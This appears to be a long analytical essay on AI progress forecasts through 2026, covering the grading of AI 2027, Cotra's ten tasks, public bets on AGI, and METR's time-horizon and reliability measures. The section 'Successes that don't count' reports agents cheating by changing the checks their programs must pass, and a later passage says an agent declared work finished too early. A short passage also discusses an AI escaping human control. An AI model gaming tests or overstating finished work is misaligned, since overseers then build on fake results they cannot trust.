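The largest change in forecasts came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. All of them now expect AI in 2027 that could replace a company's entire human research staff, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

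I put less weight on this revision than its size suggests. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and the forecasters' methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Since August, their forecasts have also assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If companies or governments do, a lack of major advances in 2027 would not show that the forecasters were wrong.

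### How *AI 2027* has scored

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the first nine months of the AI 2027 scenario with actual events and concluded that progress on the measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Giving each prediction equal weight raises the figure to 75%.

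The worst benchmark miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. The grade for time horizons is either 104% or 66%, depending on whether one grades the originally published graph, which contained an error, or the model behind it.

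Uplift scored only 17%. A reply on the blog Second Thoughts attributes this mostly to the AI Futures Project revising its estimate of how much AI had been helping at the start. METR's trial, published after the scenario, had convinced the group that its original estimate was too high. AI's help did grow during 2025, though from a lower base, and the AI Futures Project suggested in replies to readers that the grade was arguably too harsh. By November, on a closely related measure, they thought reality was five months ahead of the scenario. Uplift thus went from the worst score to ahead of schedule within nine months, largely because of two METR reports, which mainly shows that it is hard to measure.

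The authors judged that most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on pace, including the prediction that coding agents would begin to change programming while general assistants struggled to find users. They admit that some of these predictions were easy to make. They had also expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the lead was at most two months.

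In August they regraded the scenario and put the pace at 70–90%. This figure isn't quite comparable with the earlier one, because they had dropped older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, on which they did badly. The scenario's account of mid-2026 was less accurate. China had not, as far as they could tell, merged its AI projects into a national effort, and the companies' security was worse than predicted. They said their biggest error was about public attention to AI, though they suspect they chose a poor survey question to measure it.

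Revenue is already ahead of schedule for the end of 2026, but the time-horizon prediction of three working weeks, or about 120 hours, looks likely to fail. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who took part in a forecasting panel, predicted an 80% horizon of six hours and in October thought this was on track. If he is right, the horizon will be 20 times too short, or about 17 months behind at one doubling every four months.

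### Cotra's ten tasks

Cotra's forecasts are easier for an outsider to judge because they describe things people do. In January 2026 she named five tasks she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and five harder ones she gave about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives her scores as of 13 August.

| Area | About 80% likely | Status | About 20% likely | Status |
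|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Met | Match a top player at the new card game *Slay the Spire 2* | Not met |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not met |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute story with two characters | Not met, but close | Make a short film of festival standard, over ten minutes long | Not met |
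| Making games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably met | Make an excellent text game or visual novel | Not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Met | Write a paper from scratch that a top journal or conference would publish | Ambiguous |

Cotra used two AI models, Fable and Sol, for much of the checking. Fable's first answer was that the four-minute video existed, but when Cotra asked for examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. The birthday party puzzled Cotra most, because every component seemed to exist, yet nobody had documented it. She thought agents might manage it if someone put more effort and money into it than a child's party is worth.

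It is unclear whether AI met the milestone of writing a mathematics paper. It had proved results good enough to publish, but several people doubted that it could explain them well enough to write the paper alone. Cotra felt that AI had met the milestone in spirit, because she had mostly been thinking of the mathematics.

Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. The list is too short to judge her calibration well. If the true probability of success was 80% for each of the five easier tasks, and they were independent, all five would still succeed about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). She also notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them disproportionately easy for AI. The wedding, the clearest failure, requires months of dealing with other people, where she thinks poor reliability and judgment would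 hurt an agent badly. The deadline for all ten tasks is 31 December.

Her numerical forecasts have a mixed record. For 2025, she overestimated nearly every benchmark and expected AI companies to reach about $17 billion in annualized revenue, but they reached $30.5 billion. In January 2026, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon METR would report that year was 24 hours. Within two months, she thought this was much too low and guessed over 100 hours. She changed her mind because of a measurement of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66, so her new guess was well above what METR could then measure with its tasks.

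### Who missed, and by how much

Most forecasters did worse than either Cotra or *AI 2027*. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated progress most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

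Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most of the panel, predicted a top score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. The widest miss came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, in which the median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054.

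Todd thinks he and others hedged between the slow trend before 2024 and the faster one after it, when the faster one was right. He also misread low scores. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, so models can seem far from mastering a benchmark until shortly before they do.

Forecasters underestimated progress on some benchmarks in 2025 but not on others, so "almost everyone underestimated it" is too strong for that year alone. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, against an actual 40.7%. Respondents' forecasts were much too low for Cybench, a hacking benchmark (62% against 82%), but too high for SWE-bench Verified. Todd had argued publicly in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so his findings favor a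 view he already held, although he reports his own misses plainly.

Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Anyone who predicted that AI test scores would rise fast while the economy barely changed has done well so far, and Narayanan and Kapoor could accept both predictions.

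## Bets on lists of tasks

Some people on both sides have bet money on their forecasts. No single task can settle whether AI is general, so they usually bet on a list and agree how many tasks AI has to complete. That number can matter as much as the tasks themselves. If AI had an independent 50% chance of completing each task, it would complete at least eight out of ten only about 5% of the time, but at least two out of seven about 94% of the time. Gary Marcus's bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage requires eight out of ten, which helps Marcus, the skeptic. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, two AI forecasters who also bet against fast progress, required only two out of seven and lost.

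### The offer to Elon Musk

At the end of May 2022, Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it wouldn't. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, set out the terms. Marcus had drawn up five tasks with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, and AI would have to manage at least three of them:

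- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description, or by talking to someone who isn't an expert
- turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a symbolic form that a computer can verify

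Vivek Wadhwa, who writes about technology, matched the stake, and other experts raised the pool to $500,000. Musk didn't reply, so there was no bet. Marcus offered to bet a million dollars in April 2024, when Musk predicted AI smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. He offered the same amount in August 2026, when Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) reports that Musk answered neither offer.

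Musk might have done well to accept the first bet. In January 2025, the page *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* on the forecasting site Metaculus also showed that forecasters gave a 96% chance that AI would achieve at least three of the five tasks on the older list before 2030.

### Marcus against Brundage

Brundage, who had left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years there, took a bet with Marcus. They published the terms on 30 December 2024 in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

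At those stakes, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even. He and Marcus later added a note that the odds reflect Brundage's confidence and don't imply any doubt on Marcus's part. They have also promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. The odds are therefore weaker evidence of Brundage's beliefs than if he could lose $20,000 he would otherwise keep.

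Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks such as cooking because they didn't want the result to depend on advances in robot hardware. A panel of judges acceptable to both will decide, and it may take months and consult anyone it likes. The judges must decide whether AI *could* do each task at modest cost, roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, even if nobody has tried. This rule keeps AI from failing a task merely because nobody could profit from it, but the judges may have to rule on a system that nobody has built. Developers may adapt a system to a task to some extent, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

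Marcus and Brundage describe four of the tasks as things one might expect of ordinary adults, two as expert work, and four as the limit of what the most proficient humans can do. The list appears to follow that order. The last column below contains an assessment of the evidence up to December 2026, but only the judges can give a ruling.

| Task | Human level | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Ordinary adult | Disputed |
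| 2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions about it | Ordinary adult | Likely met |
| 3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts | Ordinary adult | Disputed |
| 4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult | Likely met |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert | Disputed |
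| 6. Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Expert | Disputed |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and non-fiction | Top human | Not met |
| 8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | Top human | Not met |
| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries | Top human | Disputed |
| 10. Turn arbitrary published proofs into a form a computer can verify | Top human | Likely met |

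A fair test of the film task needs a film so new that the AI has seen no review or plot summary, and someone has to judge whether the AI laughed in the right places. The novel task is easier to test. In *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly exercise in grading forecasts, Taylor thought that AI could perhaps already pass the novel task at the end of 2025, and models have improved a good deal since.

Marcus and Brundage amended the biography task to require the length and quality of a *New York Times* obituary, which is well beyond what most adults can write. In September 2026 Marcus gave examples of what smart people can usually do and machines still struggle with, and the first was avoiding making things up. The cost cap allows for building a system that checks every sentence against a source, but the judges would also have to find the writing good enough.

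For the video game task, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) cites results from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. It used fewer actions than the median human baseline on 96% of levels. The games are small and don't test quick reactions, so the results leave some doubt about whether AI can handle "almost any" video game. Ege Erdil implied that AI couldn't yet beat every game on Steam when he predicted that it would be able to within a year, but the bet requires only the basics, which is a much lower standard.

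Software can check a legal brief's citations by looking up each one in a database of cases, and ten person-weeks should be enough to add this check. But lawyers have to judge whether the brief is persuasive, and they may well disagree.

Whether an AI passes the coding task depends on how literally the judges take "bug-free". If bugs occur independently at a constant rate, a 10,000-line program has an even chance of containing none when the rate is about one bug per 14,400 lines. Few professional programmers could promise a rate that low. The experiences Wiblin collected show that agents can work on substantial projects unsupervised, which is good evidence that they are useful but doesn't meet such a strict condition.

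The evidence on books and screenplays is indirect. AI had not met two of Ajeya Cotra's harder milestones for 2026, the excellent text game and the festival-standard short film. This suggests that in August AI still couldn't produce sustained creative work of the highest quality, but it doesn't prove that AI couldn't write a prizewinning book, since a game or film needs more than good writing. The bet doesn't require an actual prize, so the outcome will depend partly on the judges' taste.

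The discovery task seemed far off in 2024. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its internal models had proved a result that settles the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Few would deny that this work is at the level of the best humans. But there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, and a judge could reasonably say that answering an old question, however hard, doesn't shift a paradigm.

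GPT-6 Astra then formalized and verified that proof, which is also the best evidence on the tenth task. The mathematician Daniel Litt had raised concerns about how the bet framed this task and discussed them with Davis, who had devised it. Under the resulting clarification, the judges will test the AI on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The proofs may rely only on theorems and definitions that existing formal libraries contain, or that the AI can build up from them with a limited amount of extra reading. The AI must succeed on all 20 papers, which a system that handled 95% of such papers would do only about 36% of the time ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$). A proof checker shows when a step fails, so the system can try again, but it could still prove a formal statement that differs subtly from the theorem in the paper.

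### Why the hardest tasks decide the bet

If AI succeeds at all six tasks below the top level, Brundage still needs two of the remaining four. Proofs will probably be one of them, and the other would then have to be a scientific discovery, a book or a screenplay.

On the assessment above, AI has likely met three tasks, and five are disputed. If the judges decided every disputed task in Brundage's favour, he would have exactly the eight he needs. He could then lose the bet over one invented fact in an obituary, unless AI learns to write a prizewinning book or screenplay by the end of 2027. Even if each of those eight tasks had an independent 90% chance of success, he would win only 43% of the time ($0.9^8 \approx 0.43$). The tasks are surely correlated, since one good system could do many of them, so his chance would be somewhat better. But the calculation shows how a person can be right about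 most of the list and still be likely to lose.

The blogger Scott Alexander noticed this problem within weeks. In Astral Codex Ten's *Links For January 2025* (2025), he agreed with Besiroglu that Brundage had given Marcus terms that were too easy. Marcus's public statements sounded to him like claims that AI was mostly hype, but the bet was about Nobel-caliber science and Pulitzer-caliber books. Alexander imagined AI making a Nobel-quality discovery in 2026 but falling just short of writing a Pulitzer-caliber book. Marcus could then claim victory, even though most people would have put progress that fast at around the 95th percentile of their expectations. Alexander didn't blame Marcus for taking the best terms available.

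Events have come fairly close to Alexander's example. Marcus and Brundage agree that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general. They don't claim that seven would be evidence against it, and reading a win for Marcus that way would be a mistake.

In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning and Brundage 17%, far below the 91% Brundage would need to break even. Yet forecasters on the same site thought Marcus was almost certain to lose on his 2022 terms, although four of those five tasks reappear in the new bet. The forecasts differ because the new bet has a deadline two years earlier, requires success on eight of ten tasks instead of three of five, and adds tasks that hardly any human can do.

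Marcus also made a shorter-term forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025, and added that he wouldn't be shocked if none had been reliably solved. Taylor judged the forecast correct, but it was fairly safe, since AI could have made a lot of progress and still solved only four. Brundage's forecast that year was something "pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" by the end of 2027.

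On 2 September 2026, Marcus put the number of tasks AI had solved at "approximately zero". This was just before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so his count excludes its game results and its work on the Navier–Stokes proof. According to the AGI Society, he pointed to the same criteria again after the release, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived. Zero looks too low for December, at least for novels, though this depends heavily on what "reliably" should mean. Marcus is also a party to the bet, which is a good reason to leave the count to judges.

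The AGI Society raises the further difficulty that two systems together may be able to do what neither can do alone. For example, OpenAI's internal model found the Navier–Stokes proof, and GPT-6 Astra formalized it. The bet allows some division of labour, but the judges may also consider how general the successful systems are. An AI company with a strong specialized system for each task could satisfy much of the list without having the general system that both men had in mind.

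### Barnett and Besiroglu's bet against fast progress

In April 2022, a LessWrong post gave more than a 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels of capability within three to seven years. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu called this strongly overstated. They offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of seven milestones would occur, either by the start of 2026 at even odds or by the start of 2030 at 3:1 in their favour.

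Four milestones were test results. AI had to score above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam; above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator; and above 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test. It also had to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A fifth milestone was a training run using over $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or a billion dollars' worth of hardware. The last two required a robot to wash dishes and put them away at nearly human speed without breaking any, and Tesla's self-driving software to make fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

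Two people took the bet. One, who goes by Tomás B., staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 version. The other, Nathan Helm-Burger, staked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 version. Barnett said at the time that he expected to lose the 2030 bet but thought the odds made it worthwhile.

Barnett's confidence soon fell, when a new model did much better on MATH. He downloaded the problems to see what had happened and found many that required little more than putting numbers into a formula. The earlier record of 6.9%, which had made the test look very hard, came from a version of GPT-2, a small and already outdated model. He concluded that the test was easier than he had thought, not that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics. One of the people betting against him replied that this was still a reason to expect faster progress, because the models must already have had much of the ability.

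Barnett later reviewed the other milestones and found similar mistakes. Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, and the trend already pointed above 90% within a few years. The computing power used in training had been doubling every six months, fast enough to reach that milestone easily if the trend held for another three and a half years. Programs could pass the APPS tests without being correct. Even 100,000 miles is less than most people drive in a lifetime. He still thought he had judged the dishes milestone correctly, but none of the others. He was shocked that he had reasoned so poorly about almost every one, and surprised that more people hadn't bet against him.

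Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023 and Besiroglu on 23 December, both more than two years before the first deadline. They paid before the milestones had formally decided the bet. The test-based milestones were eventually met. Models won gold at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, as Cotra notes in *hurtling through 2026*, though all of them failed its hardest problem. The dishes and Tesla milestones were still unmet at that point, but the bet required only two of the seven milestones.

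The concession showed that their predictions about tests were clearly wrong. It was weaker evidence for the claim they opposed, as readers had pointed out from the start. Anyone who accepted the 2030 terms risked three dollars to win one, and so needed to be at least 75% sure of winning. The original post gave a probability of only a little over 30%, and for something far more dramatic than two of these milestones. Someone who fully agreed with the post could therefore still sensibly refuse the bet.

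Someone who expects a catastrophe may also see little value in winning a bet that pays out later. The economist Bryan Caplan and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky addressed this in a separate wager on the end of the world. Caplan, the skeptic, paid in advance, and Yudkowsky pays him back with winnings if the world still exists in 2030. Without such an arrangement, a shortage of takers is poor evidence that people don't believe in short timelines.

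Another reader offered to bet on 2030 if a deliberate slowdown by the major AI companies would void the bet. After it emerged that OpenAI had spent months evaluating GPT-4 before releasing it, someone asked whether that already counted as a slowdown. The reader wasn't sure, since OpenAI had developed the model very fast and then taken its time releasing it. This problem is much harder for anyone drafting a bet on AI now, because companies are more open about delaying releases for safety reasons.

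Barnett changed his mind about more than tests, but his forecasts moved by different amounts. His median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his median date for AI that radically transforms the human condition moved from about 2070 to 2047. He thought regulation, war and other delays could keep the two far apart, and had made no bet on that gap. According to Taylor's collection, in 2025 he still didn't expect US economic growth to exceed 15% in any year through 2029, although he thought *AI 2027* would look roughly correct until about then. Besiroglu went further in 2025, betting Litt that within five years AI would produce number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, for at most $100,000 each.

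### A bet on a market crash

Other skeptics expect the money to run out first. *our bet on whether the ai market will crash* describes a wager between Remmelt and Marcus, a trader and forecaster (not Gary Marcus). If the market crashed by the end of 2026, Marcus would pay Remmelt $25,000, and if it didn't, Remmelt would pay him $5,000. Remmelt needed about a 17% chance of a crash to break even, and he thought the chance was about 25%. Marcus put it at about 4%, mostly from the possibility that fraud or internal turmoil would bring down one of the companies.

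They defined a crash as at least two of the following:

- OpenAI's annual revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's annual revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's revenue from data centers falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

By early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each already earned more than the thresholds for both years. Nvidia's sales could no longer change the outcome, since one criterion wasn't enough. Marcus asked for his money.

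The bet's result is poor evidence about whether language models will become general agents. Both men expected AI to develop more gradually than the most aggressive forecasts predicted, and they disagreed mainly about whether customers and investors would keep paying for it. Remmelt argued that AI companies were spending too much on data centers to run products that were becoming interchangeable, and he expected a crash by 2029. But he thought the crash would most plausibly begin with investors, while customers largely kept their subscriptions. Such a crash could have met at most the Nvidia criterion, so Remmelt could have been right about the market and still lost the bet.

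## One success or dependable performance

Several of Gary Marcus's tasks use the word "reliably" without specifying a success rate. Some people count a signpost as met after a single success. Evaluators usually report which tasks a system completes half the time, while employers want to know whether they can leave it to do the work. The same model can pass by one of these standards and fail badly by another.

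### When once is enough

A single success refutes a claim that AI can't do something, provided the answer wasn't in the training data. One success is also enough when the result is easy to check and remains useful. For example, once a computer has verified a proof, it doesn't matter that the system failed on its previous thousand attempts.

Misuse often works the same way, because an attacker looking for a way into a network can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. At $p = 0.05$, that chance is about 95% for sixty attempts. A system that fails 19 times out of 20 would be useless for office work, but an attacker could still do a lot of damage with it.

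The argument is weaker for an AI that would have to escape human control. People might notice a failed attempt and switch the system off, and a long plan needs most of its steps to work. Skeptics therefore have good reason to ask for dependability here, although dependability matters less if nobody notices the failures.

### How METR finds the halfway point

The best-known measure of the middle standard is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation calculates it. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt a set of tasks. For most tasks, the geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length, and for some it relies on experts' estimates. Each AI agent then attempts every task six times, and reviewers look through suspicious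 runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b},$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the time the task takes a human, and $b$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

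An agent's 27-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long the agent works. On tasks it completes, the agent is typically several times faster than a person. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than an employee who knows it well.

In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler et al., 2025) put the time horizon of the best public model at about 50 minutes. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The increase between the two papers amounts to five doublings, or one every four months, which roughly agrees with the fitted rate even though the tasks changed. Growth has also sped up. In January 2026,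 METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 131 days (4.3 months) for models released since 2023.

METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also leaves out the humans' failed attempts. Counting them raises the horizons by 28–47%, which matters when AI is compared with a person who never fails.

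Doublings of the time horizon also represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated how difficulty for AI relates to human time, using 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Getting from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

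METR has practical reasons for concentrating on 50%. To measure a 99% horizon, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the result. If one task in a hundred is impossible because of a bug, even a perfect agent scores only 99%. The same bug hardly affects an estimate of where an agent succeeds half the time. The 50% horizon is therefore a sensible measurement, but an employer can't tell from it how much work is safe to hand over.

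### From half the time to nearly always

Toby Ord proposed a simple way to convert one standard into another. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that METR's early results fit a model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Success then declines like a radioactive sample, with the 50% horizon as its half-life:

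$$p(t) = 0.5^{\,t/h}, \qquad t_p = h \log_2 (1/p).$$

Here $t_p$ is the longest task the agent completes with probability $p$. For an agent with a 50% horizon of $h = 27$ hours, more than three days' work, the model gives about 8.7 hours at 80% and 4.1 hours at 90%. At 99%, which is dependable in the everyday sense, it gives only 23 minutes.

Measured 80% horizons are shorter still. In the table, GPT-5's figures come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) and the rest come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data file. The last column applies Ord's formula to the measured 50% horizon.

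| Model | 50% horizon, measured | 80% horizon, measured | 80% horizon, constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2.3 hours | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 1.6 hours |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 1.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 3.9 hours |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 2.1 hours |
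| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 hours |

The latest 80% figure in that file is Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 6.7 hours. The choice of standard can change which model is ahead. Claude Opus 4.6 had twice GPT-5.2's horizon at 50% but almost the same one at 80%, where Gemini 3.1 Pro beat both, though the confidence intervals overlap a great deal. Cole Wyeth lost his bet because of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. Its 80% horizon of 70 minutes would not have settled the bet.

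Ord has since corrected the model. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton which found that the failure rate falls as a task proceeds. The constant-rate model is therefore too generous about tasks shorter than the 50% horizon and too harsh about longer ones. Hamilton's version adds one parameter, $K$:

$$p(t) = 0.5^{(t/h)^K}.$$

When $K = 1$ this is the original model, and when $K$ is below 1 the failure rate declines over the course of a task. Mythos Preview's two horizons imply a $K$ of about 0.66. A model with the same $K$ and a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have a horizon of 4.8 hours at 80% reliability, about an hour and a half at 90%, and under three minutes at 99%. (METR's logistic curve, fitted to the same two points, gives about five minutes at 99%.) It would succeed on a 54-hour task about a third of the time, compared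 with a quarter if the failure rate were constant.

Part of the decline may come from mixing easy and hard tasks. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had the same constant failure rate, nearly all of them would have shown mixed results. The agent tends to fail early on tasks it can't do, so the runs that last longest are mostly on tasks it handles well.

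The figures for 99% are unreliable because they lie far outside the range METR can measure, at task lengths where Fithian found that human time is a poor guide to difficulty. Even the gap between 50% and 80% is uncertain. In March, METR (2026) reported that other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both corrections applied in full to Mythos Preview, its 80% horizon would be more than half its 50% horizon, and the constant-rate model would be too pessimistic about it.

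Still, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and METR expects the same of horizons at higher success rates. If so, dependable performance follows 50% success after a fixed delay. If the 50% horizon is 5.6 times the 80% horizon, as with Mythos Preview, and both double every 3.6 months, the delay is $3.6 \log_2 5.6 \approx 9$ months. The observed delay has been a little shorter. The best 50% horizon passed three hours between August and November 2025, and the best 80% horizon did so by April 2026. The same calculation for 99%, using the two curves above, gives a delay of two and a half to three years. Someone who insists on 99% would then disagree with someone satisfied by 50% about dates, and by less than many forecasters have revised their own.

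The 50% horizon also reflects dependability. Kwa and colleagues attributed its growth largely to models becoming more reliable and better at recovering from mistakes. As the horizon grows, the success rate on shorter tasks rises too. The best model of March 2025 completed one-hour tasks a little under half the time, while a 27-hour horizon implies a success rate on such tasks of between about 92% and 97%, depending on the curve used.

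### Eight runs in a row

An agent with a high success rate on single tasks can still fail often over a series of them. If it succeeds at 90% of independent tasks, it will get through eight, the number Brundage needs, without a failure only 43% of the time. Researchers therefore distinguish *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, from *pass^k*, the chance that all of them do. For an agent with a 50% chance of success on each of eight attempts, *pass@k* is 99.6% and *pass^k* is 0.4%. A company can truthfully advertise *pass@k* even when its customers need the agent to succeed every time.

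These calculations assume that failures are independent, but GPT-5's pattern shows that they aren't when the same task is repeated. GPT-5 would complete about a third of those two-hour tasks eight times out of eight. A user who learned which tasks those were could rely on the agent for them and do the rest by hand.

A Princeton group that includes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan has tried to measure dependability separately from average success. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides dependability into four parts: whether an agent gets the same result on repeated runs, whether it handles small changes such as reworded instructions, whether its failures are predictable, and how much harm those failures do. Across 14 models and two benchmarks, the group found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. This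 supports the skeptics' complaint that headline scores make agents look better than they are. But the paper came out in February 2026, before the models with the longest horizons were released, and METR's 80% horizons have risen about sevenfold since GPT-5.

### Successes that don't count

An agent can also pass a test by cheating, for instance by changing the checks its program is supposed to pass. According to Metavert's summary of METR's reports, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs first scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours. In the same summary, the 50% horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these measurements robust.

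Even an agent that rarely cheats is likely to cheat at least once over enough jobs. If an agent cheated in 1% of jobs, independently each time, the chance of it cheating at least once in 100 jobs would be 63%. At a rate of 10%, it would be almost certain to cheat at least once.

Cheating harms dependability more than an equal number of honest errors, because a cheating agent's work looks finished. An employer loses some time to an obvious failure but may build on a fake success for months.

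### Checking, retrying and reviewing

People who think agents are already useful reply that users can check an agent's work and have it retry when it fails. With a perfect check and independent attempts, an agent that succeeds on 50% of attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five. The whole system can then be dependable even though the agent alone isn't.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, written in early 2026, gives the best evidence on this question. The method is to have the AI write a set of tests first, then improve its program against them for as long as it takes. A bad decision usually isn't fatal, because a later test exposes it. For software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, the essay estimated that public models already had a 50% horizon between a month and several years. It expected the 90% horizon to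 be far shorter. For the end of 2026, it forecast a 50% horizon of years to decades, but a 90% horizon of more like hours or days.

Even with constant testing, the gap between succeeding sometimes and succeeding nearly always remained enormous. The essay describes two projects that would take people 3 to 30 working years, on which an AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. The software had bugs and missing features, and the code was poor. The AI also tended to declare the work finished too early and needed reminders to keep going. The author thought that 15 minutes of human advice each day would help a lot, so such a system is very productive, but people can't leave it to work alone.

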